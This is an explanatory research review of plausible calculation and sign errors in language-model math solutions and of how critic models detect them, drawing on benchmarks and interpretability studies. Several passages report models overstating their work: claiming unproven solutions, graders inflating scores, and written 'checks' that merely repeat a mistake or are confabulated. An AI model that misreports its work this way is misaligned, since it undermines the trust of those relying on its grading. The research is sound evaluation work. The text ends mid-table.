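# Plausible arithmetic and algebra errors, and critics that recompute

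## Calculation errors and the critics that look for them

Language models solve mathematics problems in written steps, usually a line or a short paragraph each, that a reader can check one at a time. A critic is a language model that identifies which steps in such a solution are wrong and explains why. It can be a different model from the solver or the same model given new instructions. Developers use critics to grade and train other models, and people use them to check solutions that are too long or too hard for one person to check alone. Some of the errors a critic needs to catch are simple mistakes in arithmetic and algebra, which are easier to overlook than one might expect.

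### Calculation errors and set-up errors

Suppose a problem asks how many pencils are in 17 boxes of 24. A solver who writes 17 + 24 = 41 has added correctly but chosen the wrong operation. This is a set-up error, in which the solver uses a wrong formula or quantity or misreads the problem, though the calculation that follows may be correct. A solver who writes 17 × 24 = 398 instead of 408 has made a calculation error, which is a wrong result from the right operation.

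*Learning to Check* (2024), a paper on training models to find mistakes in grade-school word problems, uses slightly finer categories. A goal error is a step that works out something the problem already gives, something the known facts cannot determine, or something irrelevant to the question. A computational expression error is an expression that does not match the conditions of the problem, like the sum 17 + 24. Both are set-up errors. In a calculation error, the model picks the right quantity and writes the right expression but gets the wrong result. The checker looks for the three in that order and stops at the first it finds, because there is little point in checking whether the solver correctly evaluated the wrong expression.

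Shrestha, Kim and Ross (2025), in *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, turned a similar distinction into a test. They had GPT-4o rewrite each wrong solution as a short program that followed the same reasoning, then ran the program so the computer did all the arithmetic. If the program produced the right answer, the reasoning had been sound and only the calculation had failed. They checked the method by sorting 200 of the solutions by hand, and it had classified 197 of them correctly.

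Calculation errors include arithmetic slips, dropped or flipped signs, wrongly expanded brackets and miscopied numbers. Miscopying is a borderline case, because every operation on the wrong number may be correct. Shrestha and colleagues group it with arithmetic slips (their example is 1,337,042 turning into 13,337,042). *Mathematical Computation and Reasoning Errors by Large Language Models* (Zhang and Graf, 2025) also groups transcription, arithmetic and symbolic slips together as "procedural errors". This grouping makes sense for someone checking a solution, because in each case the solver intended the right step but carried it out incorrectly.

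### What makes a slip plausible

The wrong answer 398 for 17 × 24 is plausible. It is within 3% of the correct answer, 408, and its last digit is right because 7 × 4 = 28. A solver who carries 1 instead of 2 from that 28 gets 398. A reader who only asks whether 398 looks reasonable will probably accept it, and would have to redo the multiplication to find the error.

Models make mistakes of this kind. In *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, Sato (2026) asked GPT-5.2 to multiply numbers without tools or written working. It got every product right for factors up to 126, then gave 127 × 82 as 10314 instead of 10414. Sato also tested the older Qwen2.5 models on products of numbers up to 99. The largest, with 72 billion parameters, made 141 errors, 127 of which were off by a multiple of ten, up to 100. For the smallest model the share was 58%, so in this family the models that multiplied more accurately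 made more believable mistakes. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) found that when the small model Qwen3.5-2B got a product wrong, it missed by only 1.1% on average, and its wrong tens digits had the same parity as the correct digit 93% of the time. But small Llama and Gemma models did not match the correct digit's parity more often than chance.

Models seem to miss small numerical errors more often than large ones. Yee, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, planted wrong numbers in correct solutions by GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3, and let each model continue from there. All three recovered less often when the number was off by 1 than when it was off by 101. However, the models were continuing their own work, which is a different task from criticising someone else's.

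Algebra has near misses too. Take the problem of finding the positive number x for which (2x − 3)² = x² + 24. Expanding the square gives 4x² − 12x + 9 = x² + 24, which simplifies to x² − 4x − 5 = 0, and the positive root is 5. (Indeed 7² = 49 = 25 + 24.) Now suppose a solver expands the square as 4x² − 12x − 9. The rest goes flawlessly:

- 4x² − 12x − 9 = x² + 24
- 3x² − 12x − 33 = 0
- x² − 4x − 11 = 0
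- x = 2 + √15, or about 5.87

The incorrect expansion has the expected three terms with the right numbers, and its only error is one sign. Every line after the first follows from the one before it, and 2 + √15 is an ordinary kind of root for a quadratic equation.

Agarwal, Tariq J. and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, describe a real case with the same structure. They asked Qwen-2.5-72B for the determinant of a 4×4 matrix, a number computed from a grid of numbers by multiplying entries and then adding and subtracting the products in a fixed pattern. The model wrote one minus where the pattern has a plus. It did the rest of the arithmetic correctly and answered 323 instead of 83.

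### What a critic receives and returns

A critic typically receives the problem and the solution, with the steps numbered, but no answer key. It returns the number of the first wrong step, or states that there is none, and gives its reasons. For the equation above, a good critique would point to the expansion and explain that (−3) × (−3) is +9.

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) includes a critique by QwQ-32B-Preview, an open model trained to reason at length. The problem was to find a whole number n from 0 to 180 with cos n° = cos 568°. The solution under review relied on the false claim that cos θ always equals cos(180° − θ). The critic checked the solution paragraph by paragraph. It recomputed 568 − 360 = 208 and accepted that step. It then tested the cosine claim at θ = 30°, found that the two cosines had opposite signs, and identified the claim as the error. A reader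 can check this finding by repeating the 30° test.

A process reward model (PRM) does a related job but gives much less information. It is trained to score each step of a solution, and its whole output may be a row of numbers, such as 0.97, 0.94, 0.12. Someone then has to choose a threshold below which a score counts as an error. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), for example, uses 0.5 and takes the first step that scores lower as the point where the solution goes wrong. A low score on the expansion of (2x − 3)² would show a person where to look, but not that the error is in the sign. PRMs of this kind also score steps without first writing out any working. Zheng and colleagues think that being able to reason before judging is one reason the better critics outperformed the PRMs in their tests.

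A critic can check a step in three ways. Re-reading means judging the step from its text: the expansion looks like other expansions because it has an x² term, an x term and a constant. Recomputation means working out the result again and comparing it with the solver's. For the equation, the critic multiplies (2x − 3) by (2x − 3) term by term and finds +9 at the end. It can also apply the inverse operation, as in *Learning to Check*: 398 ÷ 24 is about 16.6, so 17 × 24 cannot be 398. Re-solving means solving the whole problem, or one step of it, without using the solution under review. A critic that re-solves the equation gets 5, which disagrees with the solution's answer of 2 + √15, but it still has to find out where the two diverge and which is wrong.

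A single critique can mix these, as QwQ's did. Recomputing can also help without a calculator. Shrestha and colleagues collected 40 calculations that GPT-4o had got wrong in word problems with numbers between 100 and 1,000, and gave them to the model again as bare arithmetic. It got half of them right.

### Scoring a critic

A critic's detection rate is the share of wrong steps or solutions that it flags. A false alarm is a correct step or solution that it flags as wrong. Neither the detection rate nor the false alarm rate means much alone, since a critic that flags everything has a perfect detection rate.

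Many tests require the critic to do more than report that a solution contains an error. In first-error identification, it must name the earliest wrong step or declare the solution free of errors. Stopping at the earliest error avoids having to judge later lines such as x² − 4x − 11 = 0, which follows correctly from the line above but is false for the original problem. People can reasonably disagree about whether such a line is wrong, but the faulty expansion is wrong by either standard.

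The best-known test of this sort is ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 solutions by twelve open models to problems ranging from grade-school arithmetic to mathematical olympiads. Experts with doctoral-level training marked the first wrong step in each solution, or marked the solution correct.

ProcessBench combines two accuracies into one score. Let *w* be the share of wrong solutions for which the critic names the right step, and *c* the share of correct solutions that it passes. The F1 score is their harmonic mean:

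F1 = 2*wc* / (*w* + *c*)

Suppose a critic flags 70 of 100 wrong solutions, correctly locates the error in 60 of those, and wrongly flags 10 of 100 correct solutions. Its detection rate is 70%, but *w* is 60% and *c* is 90%, so its F1 is 72%. A critic that approves everything has a *w* of 0% and a *c* of 100%, so its F1 is 0%, although the ordinary average of the two is 50%.

The F1 score has two drawbacks for studying calculation errors. First, a critic with *w* = 90% and *c* = 60% would also get 72%, though it misses far fewer mistakes and raises far more false alarms. Second, ProcessBench does not label errors by type, so the score does not distinguish a flipped sign from a gap in the logic.

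### How often models miscalculate

How often models make calculation errors depends heavily on the model, the size of the numbers and whether the model may write out its working. In tests by Shrestha and colleagues in early 2025, GPT-4o made arithmetic or copying errors, and no other kind, in 0.1% of word problems with one- and two-digit numbers and in 5.2% of those with numbers in the millions. The reasoning model o3-mini made between zero and two such errors per hundred problems, with no clear rise as the numbers grew. Zhang and Graf had four models multiply 30 pairs of five-digit numbers. OpenAI's o1 got all 30 right, DeepSeek-V3 got 28 and GPT-4o got 2. DeepSeek-R1 got only 4, although it reasons at length before answering, as o1 does.

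Models do worse when they have to answer immediately. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked models to add two numbers of up to 100 digits and give only the sum. Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all became less accurate as the numbers got longer, mostly because they misaligned digits or mishandled a carry in a column that summed to 9 or 10. Gemini did much better when it could run code, and its remaining errors came from not using code or from miscopying the result.

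Models are prone to sign errors in longer calculations. *LinAlg-Bench* (Agarwal, Rajbhar and Tariq J., 2026) gave ten models matrix problems without tools and traced each of 1,156 wrong answers to its first faulty step. In 270 of them, that step had the right magnitude but the wrong sign. Four of the weaker models made 221 of these errors, and Gemini 3.0 Pro made none.

Calculation errors cause a minority of failures. Yoshida, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Improving Mathematical Reasoning Capabilities in Large Language Models*, checked by hand 583 problems that Llama-3.3-70B got wrong in a standard set of 5,000 competition-style questions. They counted 135 errors of arithmetic, algebra or counting, 230 of logic and 185 of understanding the problem. In *SAHM* (2026), a test of financial reasoning in Arabic, calculation mistakes made up 20% of GPT-5's accounting errors, and picking or applying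 the wrong concept made up 70%. *Learning to Check* reports a lower share, 81 calculation errors among 541 wrong solutions, but it counted only solutions that its own checker had caught, so the true share was higher if calculation errors are harder to catch than other errors.

Newer models have surpassed nearly all of these, and several of the tests didn't allow tools or written working, so the figures are a better guide to where slips occur than to how often a model of late 2026 makes them. Models do still make them. In October 2026 OpenAI withdrew three mathematics manuscripts written by a model because of a sign error. Even when slips are rare, a long solution is more likely to contain one. Bie and colleagues found that carrying mistakes are roughly independent, so a sum with *n* risky carries is correct with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the chance of a slip at each. If the same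 were true of whole solutions, which is a rough assumption, one slip per thousand calculations would spoil about 18% of solutions that contain 200 calculations.

A person who relies on a critique gets little warning when this happens. *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) graded eleven reasoning models on the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. The models were generally good at algebra and arithmetic, and their failures were mostly logical, but they almost always claimed to have solved the problem whether or not they had. Models acting as graders often missed these failures, even when given a marking scheme and a verified solution, and in the worst case they inflated a score about 22-fold. Expertise does not fully protect against missed errors either. ProcessBench's annotators had doctoral-level training and only had to find the error in a finished solution, yet Zheng and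 colleagues report that they grew hesitant when they were unsure how the problem should be solved. They were eventually given reference solutions, which someone who turns to a critic for help usually does not have.

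## Why a critic that re-reads a step accepts a wrong calculation

A critic that accepts 17 × 24 = 398 may well be able to multiply 17 by 24. The clearest evidence of how this happens comes from small models, because researchers can record and alter their activations (the internal numbers a model produces as it processes text) while the model judges a sum. *The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to four small models and very easy addition problems.

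### Comparing the written numbers

The models were Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a version of it trained for mathematics, Llama-3.2-3B and Phi-3-Mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters. Each read a short word problem with a worked solution. For example, Jane has 5 apples and buys 8 more, and the solution states that 5 + 8 = 13, so Jane has 13 apples. The text then broke off partway through a sentence about whether the reasoning was valid, and the model's next word was its verdict, so it couldn't write any working first. The researchers filled eight differently worded templates with thousands of combinations of names, objects and numbers. Every problem required adding two single-digit numbers with a total of at least 10.

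They planted errors in either the sum ("5 + 8 = 16", followed by 13 apples) or the final answer ("5 + 8 = 13", followed by 16 apples). In another test, they put the same wrong number in both places ("5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples."). They paired every flawed solution with a correct one and gave a model credit only if it judged both correctly, so random guessing would score 25%.

| Model | Pairs judged correctly when only the sum is wrong | Pairs judged correctly when sum and answer have the same wrong number |
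|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 60.5% | 12.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B | 99.0% | 3.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 87.7% | 12.3% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 89.5% | 41.0% |

The mathematics model does far worse than guessing on the second test because it labels almost everything valid, although the first test alone makes it look like a nearly perfect checker of sums. Yet all four models gave the right total every time they had to complete the sum themselves.

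Bertolazzi and colleagues used activation patching to find the parts of each model that produce the verdict. The method takes three runs. In the first, the model reads a solution with an error and answers "invalid", and the researchers save its activations. In the second, it reads the correct version and answers "valid". In the third, it rereads the correct version, but they replace one component's activations with the saved ones. If the verdict shifts towards "invalid", that component helps produce the "invalid" verdict. Testing every connection this way would take too long, so they used a standard approximation that estimates the effects together. Less than 0.1% of a model's connections were enough to reproduce its verdicts.

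Many of the important connections involved attention heads in the middle layers. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and an attention head is a component that brings information from earlier in the text to the current word. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, one head in layer 12 of 28 linked the digits of the final answer to the digits of the written sum. The link was strong where the digits matched and weak where they differed. The researchers found such "consistency heads" in all four models. A head like this responds to a mismatch between 13 and 16 no matter which number is wrong, but it has no mismatch to respond to when 16 appears in both places.

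They then tested whether these heads controlled the verdict. They gave Qwen-2.5-1.5B solutions with the same wrong number in both places, but made six consistency heads behave as if only the sum were wrong and amplified that pattern about threefold. Accuracy rose sharply, although the text and the arithmetic had not changed.

### Why the order of the layers matters

The model does compute that 5 + 8 is 13, but too late to use the result when it checks the solution. The same patching method showed that the components that do the addition are mostly in the upper layers. A simple classifier trained to read the correct total from the activations also succeeded only there. A layer can use only what the layers below it have produced, so the comparison in the middle layers happens before the correct total is available.

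If this explanation is right, supplying the total earlier should help. Bertolazzi and colleagues took the activations from layer 22 of Qwen-2.5-1.5B, where the total is readable, and added them to layer 1. Accuracy on solutions with the same wrong number in both places rose by about 81 points, to roughly 93%. The score also required the model to accept correct solutions, so the gain could not have come simply from rejecting more solutions. Accuracy on solutions where only the sum was wrong hardly fell. The mathematics model and Phi-3-Mini also improved a lot, but Llama only modestly, which the researchers attributed to the crudeness of the method.

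Writing out the calculation can have the same effect without any intervention. When a model writes "5 + 8 = 13", the 13 becomes part of the text it processes next. It enters at the first layer, so the middle layers can compare it with the 16 in the solution. A critic that must give its verdict immediately cannot write out the result first. The same limitation probably applies to process reward models that score a step without writing anything, though the experiment did not include one.

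The experiment covers only one operation, on numbers small enough that the models never got the sum wrong, and the approximation may have missed parts of the mechanism. The layer explanation also doesn't fully account for the differences between models. Phi-3-Mini did best on the hardest test, and its middle layers already contained some information about the correct total, which fits the explanation. But the mathematics model did worst, even though its middle layers seem to have contained some of that information too. Having the total early enough may not help if the model doesn't compare it with anything.

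### What activations reveal about a model's own slips

The researchers planted the errors in these tests. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (Sun, Stolfo and Sachan, 2025) studied errors that a model made by itself. The researchers used Gemma 2 2B, which adds three-digit numbers correctly more than 98% of the time, and collected 800 sums, balanced between right and wrong answers. They then trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations, on activations from just before the model wrote its answer. One probe predicted the hundreds digit that the model was about to write, and another predicted the correct one. In the last few layers, both were right more than 90% of the time, so comparing their predictions was a good way to detect errors.

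To test whether the second probe had learned to add, the researchers checked what probes could read from layer 5. The two numbers to be added were almost fully readable there, but the total was not, although a probe that could add should have been able to compute it. Sun and colleagues cautiously conclude that the upper layers hold partial and noisy information about the correct answer, which the model may fail to turn into the right digit. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) reports similar evidence from sums of three numbers. A probe could usually recover the correct total of a column before carrying, even though half of the answers in the test set were wrong. The errors came mainly from the carry.

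The error detectors also worked on steps within word problems, with 80–90% accuracy when the model wrote each step as an equation and up to 72% when it wrote freely. But flagging an error rarely led the model to correct it. Sun and colleagues used a detector to flag 200 steps, of which 178 were really wrong, then told the model that the step looked suspicious and had it redo the sum. The best wording fixed 21 of the 178 errors (11.8%), and a prompt that mentioned computing the sum step by step fixed only 6.2%. Each of these prompts ended with the original equation up to the equals sign, so the model still had to produce the total straight away. A second attempt made the same way will often repeat the error, so a critic that recomputes would probably do better to write out the columns and carries.

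### The same error in a different place

Whether a model corrects an error also depends on who appears to have made it. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) gave models identical errors either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, which the model could then continue. For example, the model corrected "The answer is 3" when it followed the question "What is the answer of 1 + 1?" in the user's message, but stopped without correcting it when the same sentence was in its own reply.

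Tsui tested 14 open models that were not trained to reason at length, or had that mode switched off. The errors were in trivial questions, grade-school word problems and harder competition-style problems. On the word problems, the models reached the right answer 88% of the time on average when the error was in the user's message, and 18% when it was in their own reply. Tsui defines the "blind spot" as

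1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

The average across models and problem sets was 64.5%. Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger closed model, had an average blind spot of 41%.

The question and the error are the same in both versions, so lack of knowledge can't explain this gap. Tsui attributes it to ordinary training examples, which rarely show a model correcting itself. In the non-reasoning training sets Tsui examined, the typical example contained no words like "wait" or "hold on", whereas examples written by reasoning models often contained dozens. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89% and raised accuracy on the word problems from 18% to 80%. Training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples with self-correction reduced its blind spot by 76%.

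These results favour giving the solution to a separate critic, or at least presenting it in a new message, over asking a model to notice errors as it writes. But they don't show that the critic will find the wrong step. Tsui measured whether the model reached the right final answer, which it could do by ignoring the faulty solution and solving the problem afresh. The planted errors may also have been easier to fix than natural ones. When Tsui showed three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters their own earlier mistakes as part of a user's message, the models reached the right answer in only 4–11% of cases.

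### Critics that write but do not recompute

A critic that writes a paragraph about each step should do better than one that answers in a single word, but only if the paragraph contains a new calculation to compare with the solver's. In *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that some critiques Qwen3-8B wrote with its extended reasoning mode switched off merely repeated the solver's mistake.

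In one problem, the number of bandages left was x − 16 + 100 − 25. The solution gave x + 44. The critic rewrote the expression as x + 69 − 25 = x + 44 and reported no error. But −16 + 100 is 84, so the right answer is x + 59. In another problem, the solver expanded a product incorrectly and got a⁴ − 152a² + 196 = 0. The critic repeated the solver's algebra and approved it. The correct equation is a⁴ − 197a² + 196 = 0, which differs in only one coefficient.

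Zhou and colleagues suspected that the critic's verdict on a step was largely settled before it began the paragraph about that step, and that the paragraph then justified the verdict. To test this, they had the critic judge a set of flawed solutions 16 times each, and kept the solutions that it sometimes accepted in full and sometimes faulted at the right step. They recorded the critic's activations at the paragraph break just before it discussed the wrong step, then subtracted the average for the mistaken acceptances from the average for the correct rejections. The difference is a direction in the model's activations from accepting to rejecting.

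When the researchers added this direction to the activations at every paragraph break, the critic became stricter. It wrote that −16 + 100 was 84, not 69, and corrected the answer to x + 59. It also expanded the product for itself, got 197 instead of 152, and rejected the step. They had not given it either result. On the competition-style problems in ProcessBench, the best setting reduced by a third the number of flawed solutions that the critic passed as fully correct. A similar direction for leniency reduced false alarms by 56.5%.

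Making a critic stricter on every solution also makes it reject more correct ones, so the researchers developed a selective version, VerifySteer. A small classifier uses the critic's activations to estimate whether a solution is likely to be correct. VerifySteer then makes the critic stricter on solutions that are probably wrong and more lenient on those that are probably right, with no adjustment when the estimate falls in between. It also makes no adjustment at paragraph breaks where the activations already point in the right direction.

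The table shows the results on ProcessBench and on Hard2Verify, a test with problems from recent contests such as the International Mathematical Olympiad. *w* is the critic's accuracy on wrong solutions, and *c* is its accuracy on correct ones. The ProcessBench figures are averages over its four parts.

| Critic and test | Instructions | *w* | *c* | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, ProcessBench | Basic prompt | 12% | 86% | 20.9 |
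| | Stricter prompt | 16% | 61% | 25.1 |
| | Stricter prompt and VerifySteer | 19% | 69% | 29.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, ProcessBench | Basic prompt | 55% | 82% | 65.9 |
| | Stricter prompt | 61% | 83% | 69.9 |
| | Stricter prompt and VerifySteer | 64% | 84% | 72.3 |
| Qwen3-8B with extended reasoning, Hard2Verify | Basic prompt | 13% | 94% | 22.4 |
| | Stricter prompt | 18% | 79% | 29.1 |
| | Stricter prompt and VerifySteer | 22% | 76% | 33.4 |

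With the stricter prompt for ProcessBench, the critic had to be as critical as possible and verify, recalculate or reflect on each paragraph. This prompt alone produced more than half of the 8-billion-parameter model's total improvement. VerifySteer added a little more, about as much as a majority vote over four critiques, with roughly a quarter of the compute. The smallest model still missed most errors with both, so pushing a critic towards rejection doesn't make up for a lack of ability.

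The two corrected calculations are good evidence that this critic could do these calculations but hadn't done them. However, they are hand-picked, and the overall gains don't show how often the critic began to recalculate. The acceptance direction may also partly reflect whether the critic had already detected some sign of the error by the time it reached that paragraph, as well as how lenient it was.

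Other work suggests that text that looks like checking may not affect the result. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) examined 1,704 verification-like steps in the written reasoning of several models and tracked the probability of the model's answer throughout. The answer the model had settled on never changed during these steps. However, the study had already flagged the steps as confabulated, so this doesn't tell us what share of all written checks have no effect.

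### The missing sign in (2x − 3)²

The solver in the earlier example ended the expansion with −9 instead of +9 and carried the mistake into the later lines. This is the algebraic version of writing 16 in both places. If one line had −9 and the next had +9, a critic that compares the lines would have a good chance of noticing.

A critic that writes "expanding the square gives 4x² − 12x − 9, which is correct" hasn't shown that it checked the step, because it could have copied the expression from the solution. To catch the error, it needs to work out the last term itself before it writes a verdict. If it starts with "this step is correct", it is likely to defend that judgement in the rest of the paragraph, much as in the bandage example. This is an extrapolation, because no one has traced the mechanism for algebra as Bertolazzi and colleagues did for sums, but the written critique of a⁴ − 152a²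 + 196 = 0 did fail in this way.

### Large reasoning models

Much of this should matter less for large models that reason at length. They usually write a lot before giving a verdict and often recompute without being told to, as QwQ-32B-Preview did when it checked 568 − 360. Once the new result is written out, the order of the layers no longer prevents the comparison. In Tsui's tests, reasoning models had a small blind spot or a negative one, meaning they did slightly better when the error was in their own reply. A large model may also have the result of an easy sum ready in its earlier layers, but Bertolazzi and colleagues left larger models to future work.

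This explanation should still apply to any step that a reasoning model decides not to recompute. In a solution with 200 calculations, a critic may rework the ones that look difficult and only read the rest, and a plausible slip, by definition, doesn't look difficult. The Hard2Verify results show that extended reasoning doesn't guarantee a strict critic. With the basic prompt, Qwen3-8B located the error in only 13% of the flawed solutions, while passing 94% of the correct ones. But Qwen3-8B is a small model, the problems were very hard, and many of the errors were probably gaps in a proof rather than slips in arithmetic, so the result is weak evidence of how often the best models of late 2026 overlook a wrong sign.

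The word "recompute" in a critique also doesn't prove much by itself. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026), a study of excessive checking by reasoning models, sorts written checks by whether they replace a wrong belief with a correct one. It gives "Let me recompute... I still get 70" as an example of a check that corrects nothing. The 70 may have been right, or the model may have repeated its mistake, and a reader can tell which only if the model shows its working.

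## How often critics catch calculation errors

Two studies have compared how well critics handle different types of error, and their results for calculation errors differ. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning of Large Language Models*, found that calculation errors were the hardest of nine types, with an average accuracy of 26.3% against 45.6% for the easiest. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?*, found that most models recognised calculation errors better than any other common type. Both results could be right, because the studies gave critics very different solutions to check.

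### Planted errors in short solutions

Li and colleagues began with correct solutions to two sets of word problems, one at grade-school level and one harder. GPT-4 rewrote each solution to include one error of a chosen type in one step. This produced 1,800 flawed solutions, 200 for each type. To create a calculation error, GPT-4 changed the result of a step but not the expression. In one example, a solution that averages three travel times gives 168 ÷ 3 = 55 instead of 56.

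The critics had four tasks: say whether a solution contained an error, find the first wrong step, name the type of error, and correct the solution. Calculation errors ranked last, at 26.3% averaged over all four tasks and six models, but the averaging doesn't explain that rank. Critics noticed 35.0% of calculation errors, against 53.2% of errors overall, and located 20.3%, against 33.7% overall. Calculation errors scored above average only when critics had to name the type, and that may be partly because some models used the label too freely. GPT-3.5, for example, labelled far more wrong-operator errors as calculation errors than as wrong-operator errors.

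The gap was widest for the two strongest models. The table shows how often each critic reported an error in a flawed solution, averaged over the four tasks.

| Critic | Calculation errors | All nine types |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 68.1% | 93.7% |
| GLM-4 | 46.8% | 85.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 36.6% | 54.2% |
| Gemini Pro | 12.8% | 35.0% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 67.5% | 65.8% |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 26.5% | 28.5% |

GPT-4 detected at least 93% of the errors of every type except calculation errors, which made up a ninth of the test but more than half of the errors it missed.

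The way the researchers planted the errors probably explains much of this. After GPT-4 changed a result, it carried the wrong number into the later steps, so the solution stayed internally consistent. Most of the other error types leave a mismatch in the text, such as a solver dividing by 20 where the problem gives a speed of 10 miles per hour. A critic can find that mismatch by comparing the solution with the problem, but no such comparison reveals that 168 ÷ 3 isn't 55. Li and colleagues also found that critics did better when the solution stopped at the wrong step than when it continued to the end. This fits the explanation, although the result combines all nine error types.

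Critics also did better when the researchers told them which type of error to look for. On the grade-school problems, GPT-3.5 located 29.4% of the wrong steps, up from 14.7%, and GPT-4 located 87.8%, up from 84.3%. Someone checking a new solution doesn't know the error type in advance, but they could ask for a separate pass that looks only for calculation errors.

### Natural errors in long solutions

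DeltaBench, by He and colleagues, contains 1,236 long solutions by three reasoning models: QwQ-32B-Preview, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. Fewer than half are in mathematics, and the rest are in programming, science and general reasoning. The models made all the errors themselves. Annotators with advanced degrees worked section by section, where a section covers one subtask and may contain many steps. The average solution has 16 sections.

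A critic had to list every wrong section. Its score was the ordinary F1, which is the harmonic mean of recall and precision. Recall is the detection rate for wrong sections, and precision is the share of flagged sections that really are wrong. (It isn't comparable with ProcessBench's F1, which doesn't use precision.)

Critics handled calculation errors best, but their scores were still low. DeepSeek-V3 had an F1 of 36% on calculation errors and 23% on strategy errors, where the solver chose an unsuitable approach. A PRM built on Llama-3.1-8B scored 22% on calculation errors and much less on the other four common types. GPT-4 Turbo had the highest F1 across all error types, 40.8%, while the reasoning models o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1 scored only 27.0% and 28.4%.

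### What could explain the conflict

| | Li and colleagues | He and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source of errors | GPT-4 planted one per solution | The solvers made them |
| Solutions | Short answers to word problems | Long reasoning in several subjects |
| "Calculation error" | Wrong result from a correct expression | Also covers errors with formulas, variables and units |
| Compared with | Invented facts, wrong operators, missing steps and others | Strategy errors and other common types |
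| Score | Accuracy on flawed solutions only | F1, which false alarms reduce |

Li and colleagues define calculation errors more narrowly than DeltaBench does. They count unit-conversion errors and misused formulas as separate types, and critics did better on both. Pooling all three types gives a class closer to DeltaBench's and a rough test of how much the definition matters. Critics' average accuracy on the pooled class is 32.8%, which is no longer the lowest but is still below the overall average of 35.3%. The pooled class still ranks last when critics only have to notice that something is wrong.

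The other error types in each study probably matter more. An invented fact in a five-line word problem is easy to spot because the problem doesn't mention it. A poor choice of strategy in an olympiad problem may be impossible to recognise without knowing how to solve it. Calculation errors could therefore be equally hard to catch in both studies and still rank last in one and first in the other.

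Calculation errors may also be easier to catch in long reasoning than in a short solution. Reasoning models often recheck their work, so the same quantity may appear twice with different values. A critic could then notice the disagreement without recomputing anything, whereas the solutions in which Li and colleagues planted errors lacked most such clues. This explanation is a guess, since He and colleagues don't report how many of the calculation errors contradicted something elsewhere in the solution. Natural errors may also include some large, obvious ones.

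Better models are a less convincing explanation. Most of the critics in DeltaBench were newer, but both studies tested GPT-4 Turbo. It located the first wrong step in 84% of Li and colleagues' grade-school solutions and 71% of their harder ones, but the first wrong section in only 57% of DeltaBench's solutions. In DeltaBench, critics' F1 also fell as solutions got longer.

Li and colleagues' result is the more relevant warning for someone who wants a calculation checked, because it isolates the usual form of this error, a wrong number in an otherwise consistent solution. DeltaBench is better evidence about the errors reasoning models actually make, but it doesn't show that critics catch most of the calculation errors among them.

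### Tests close to pure arithmetic

Another way to isolate calculation errors is to use problems that involve little except calculation. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) uses such problems in one part of BIG-Bench Mistake, a set of 2,186 solutions by Google's PaLM 2 with the first mistake marked. That part has 300 solutions to multistep arithmetic problems, averaging five steps each. People without special expertise marked the mistakes and agreed with each other almost perfectly.

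The critic had to name the first wrong step or report that there was none. GPT-4 was correct on 44% of the arithmetic solutions when it judged the whole solution at once, 43% when it gave a yes or no for each step, and 41% when it wrote out a check of each step first. GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro and PaLM 2 scored between 20% and 26%. That is little or no better than the 21% a critic would have scored by always answering "no mistake", since 62 of the 300 solutions contain no mistake.

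The arithmetic problems weren't consistently the hardest. With written checks, GPT-4 was right on 91% of solutions that tracked shuffled objects, but only 10% of those on logical deduction. The scores are grouped by task, not by type of error, so a mistake in an arithmetic solution could be a miscopied number or a skipped term rather than a wrong sum.

Written checks didn't help with the arithmetic, which is surprising because writing down a new result can help a model a lot. One reason may be that the overall score hides a trade-off. Across the five tasks, critics that checked each step in writing were much less accurate on solutions without mistakes than critics that judged the whole solution at once. GPT-4 may also have recomputed some steps wrongly, or written about them without recomputing.

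In *LLM Critics Help Catch Bugs in Mathematics*, Gao, Cai and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4 Turbo judged steps correctly 85.1% of the time on grade-school problems and 59.7% on competition-style ones. They also trained a PRM on 30,000 written explanations of why steps were right or wrong, then on labels as usual. It recognised every type of error better than a PRM trained on labels alone, with the largest gains on logical errors and irrelevant steps. This may be because explanations teach a model what sound reasoning looks like but don't give it a way to redo a calculation, since the finished PRM still scores each step without writing any working.

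PRMBench, a 2025 test for PRMs, also uses planted errors. A language model inserted them into correct solutions, and people checked the results. Planting errors makes it easier to control what kind a critic sees, but they may not resemble the ones models make on their own.

### Newer critics and harder problems

The best figures for stronger critics come from *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025). It uses 80 problems, most of which ask for a proof, from recent mathematical olympiads and similar contests. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the solutions without tools. Annotators, most with graduate training in mathematics or a related field, then judged all 1,860 steps in 200 solutions. Grading one solution took an average of 90 minutes, before any review.

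Pandit and colleagues tested 29 critics and PRMs. They mainly score single steps by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the detection rate and the share of correct steps that the critic accepts, so a critic that accepts every step gets 50%.

| Critic | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78.7% | 5.7% | 86.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.6% | 11.9% | 83.4% |
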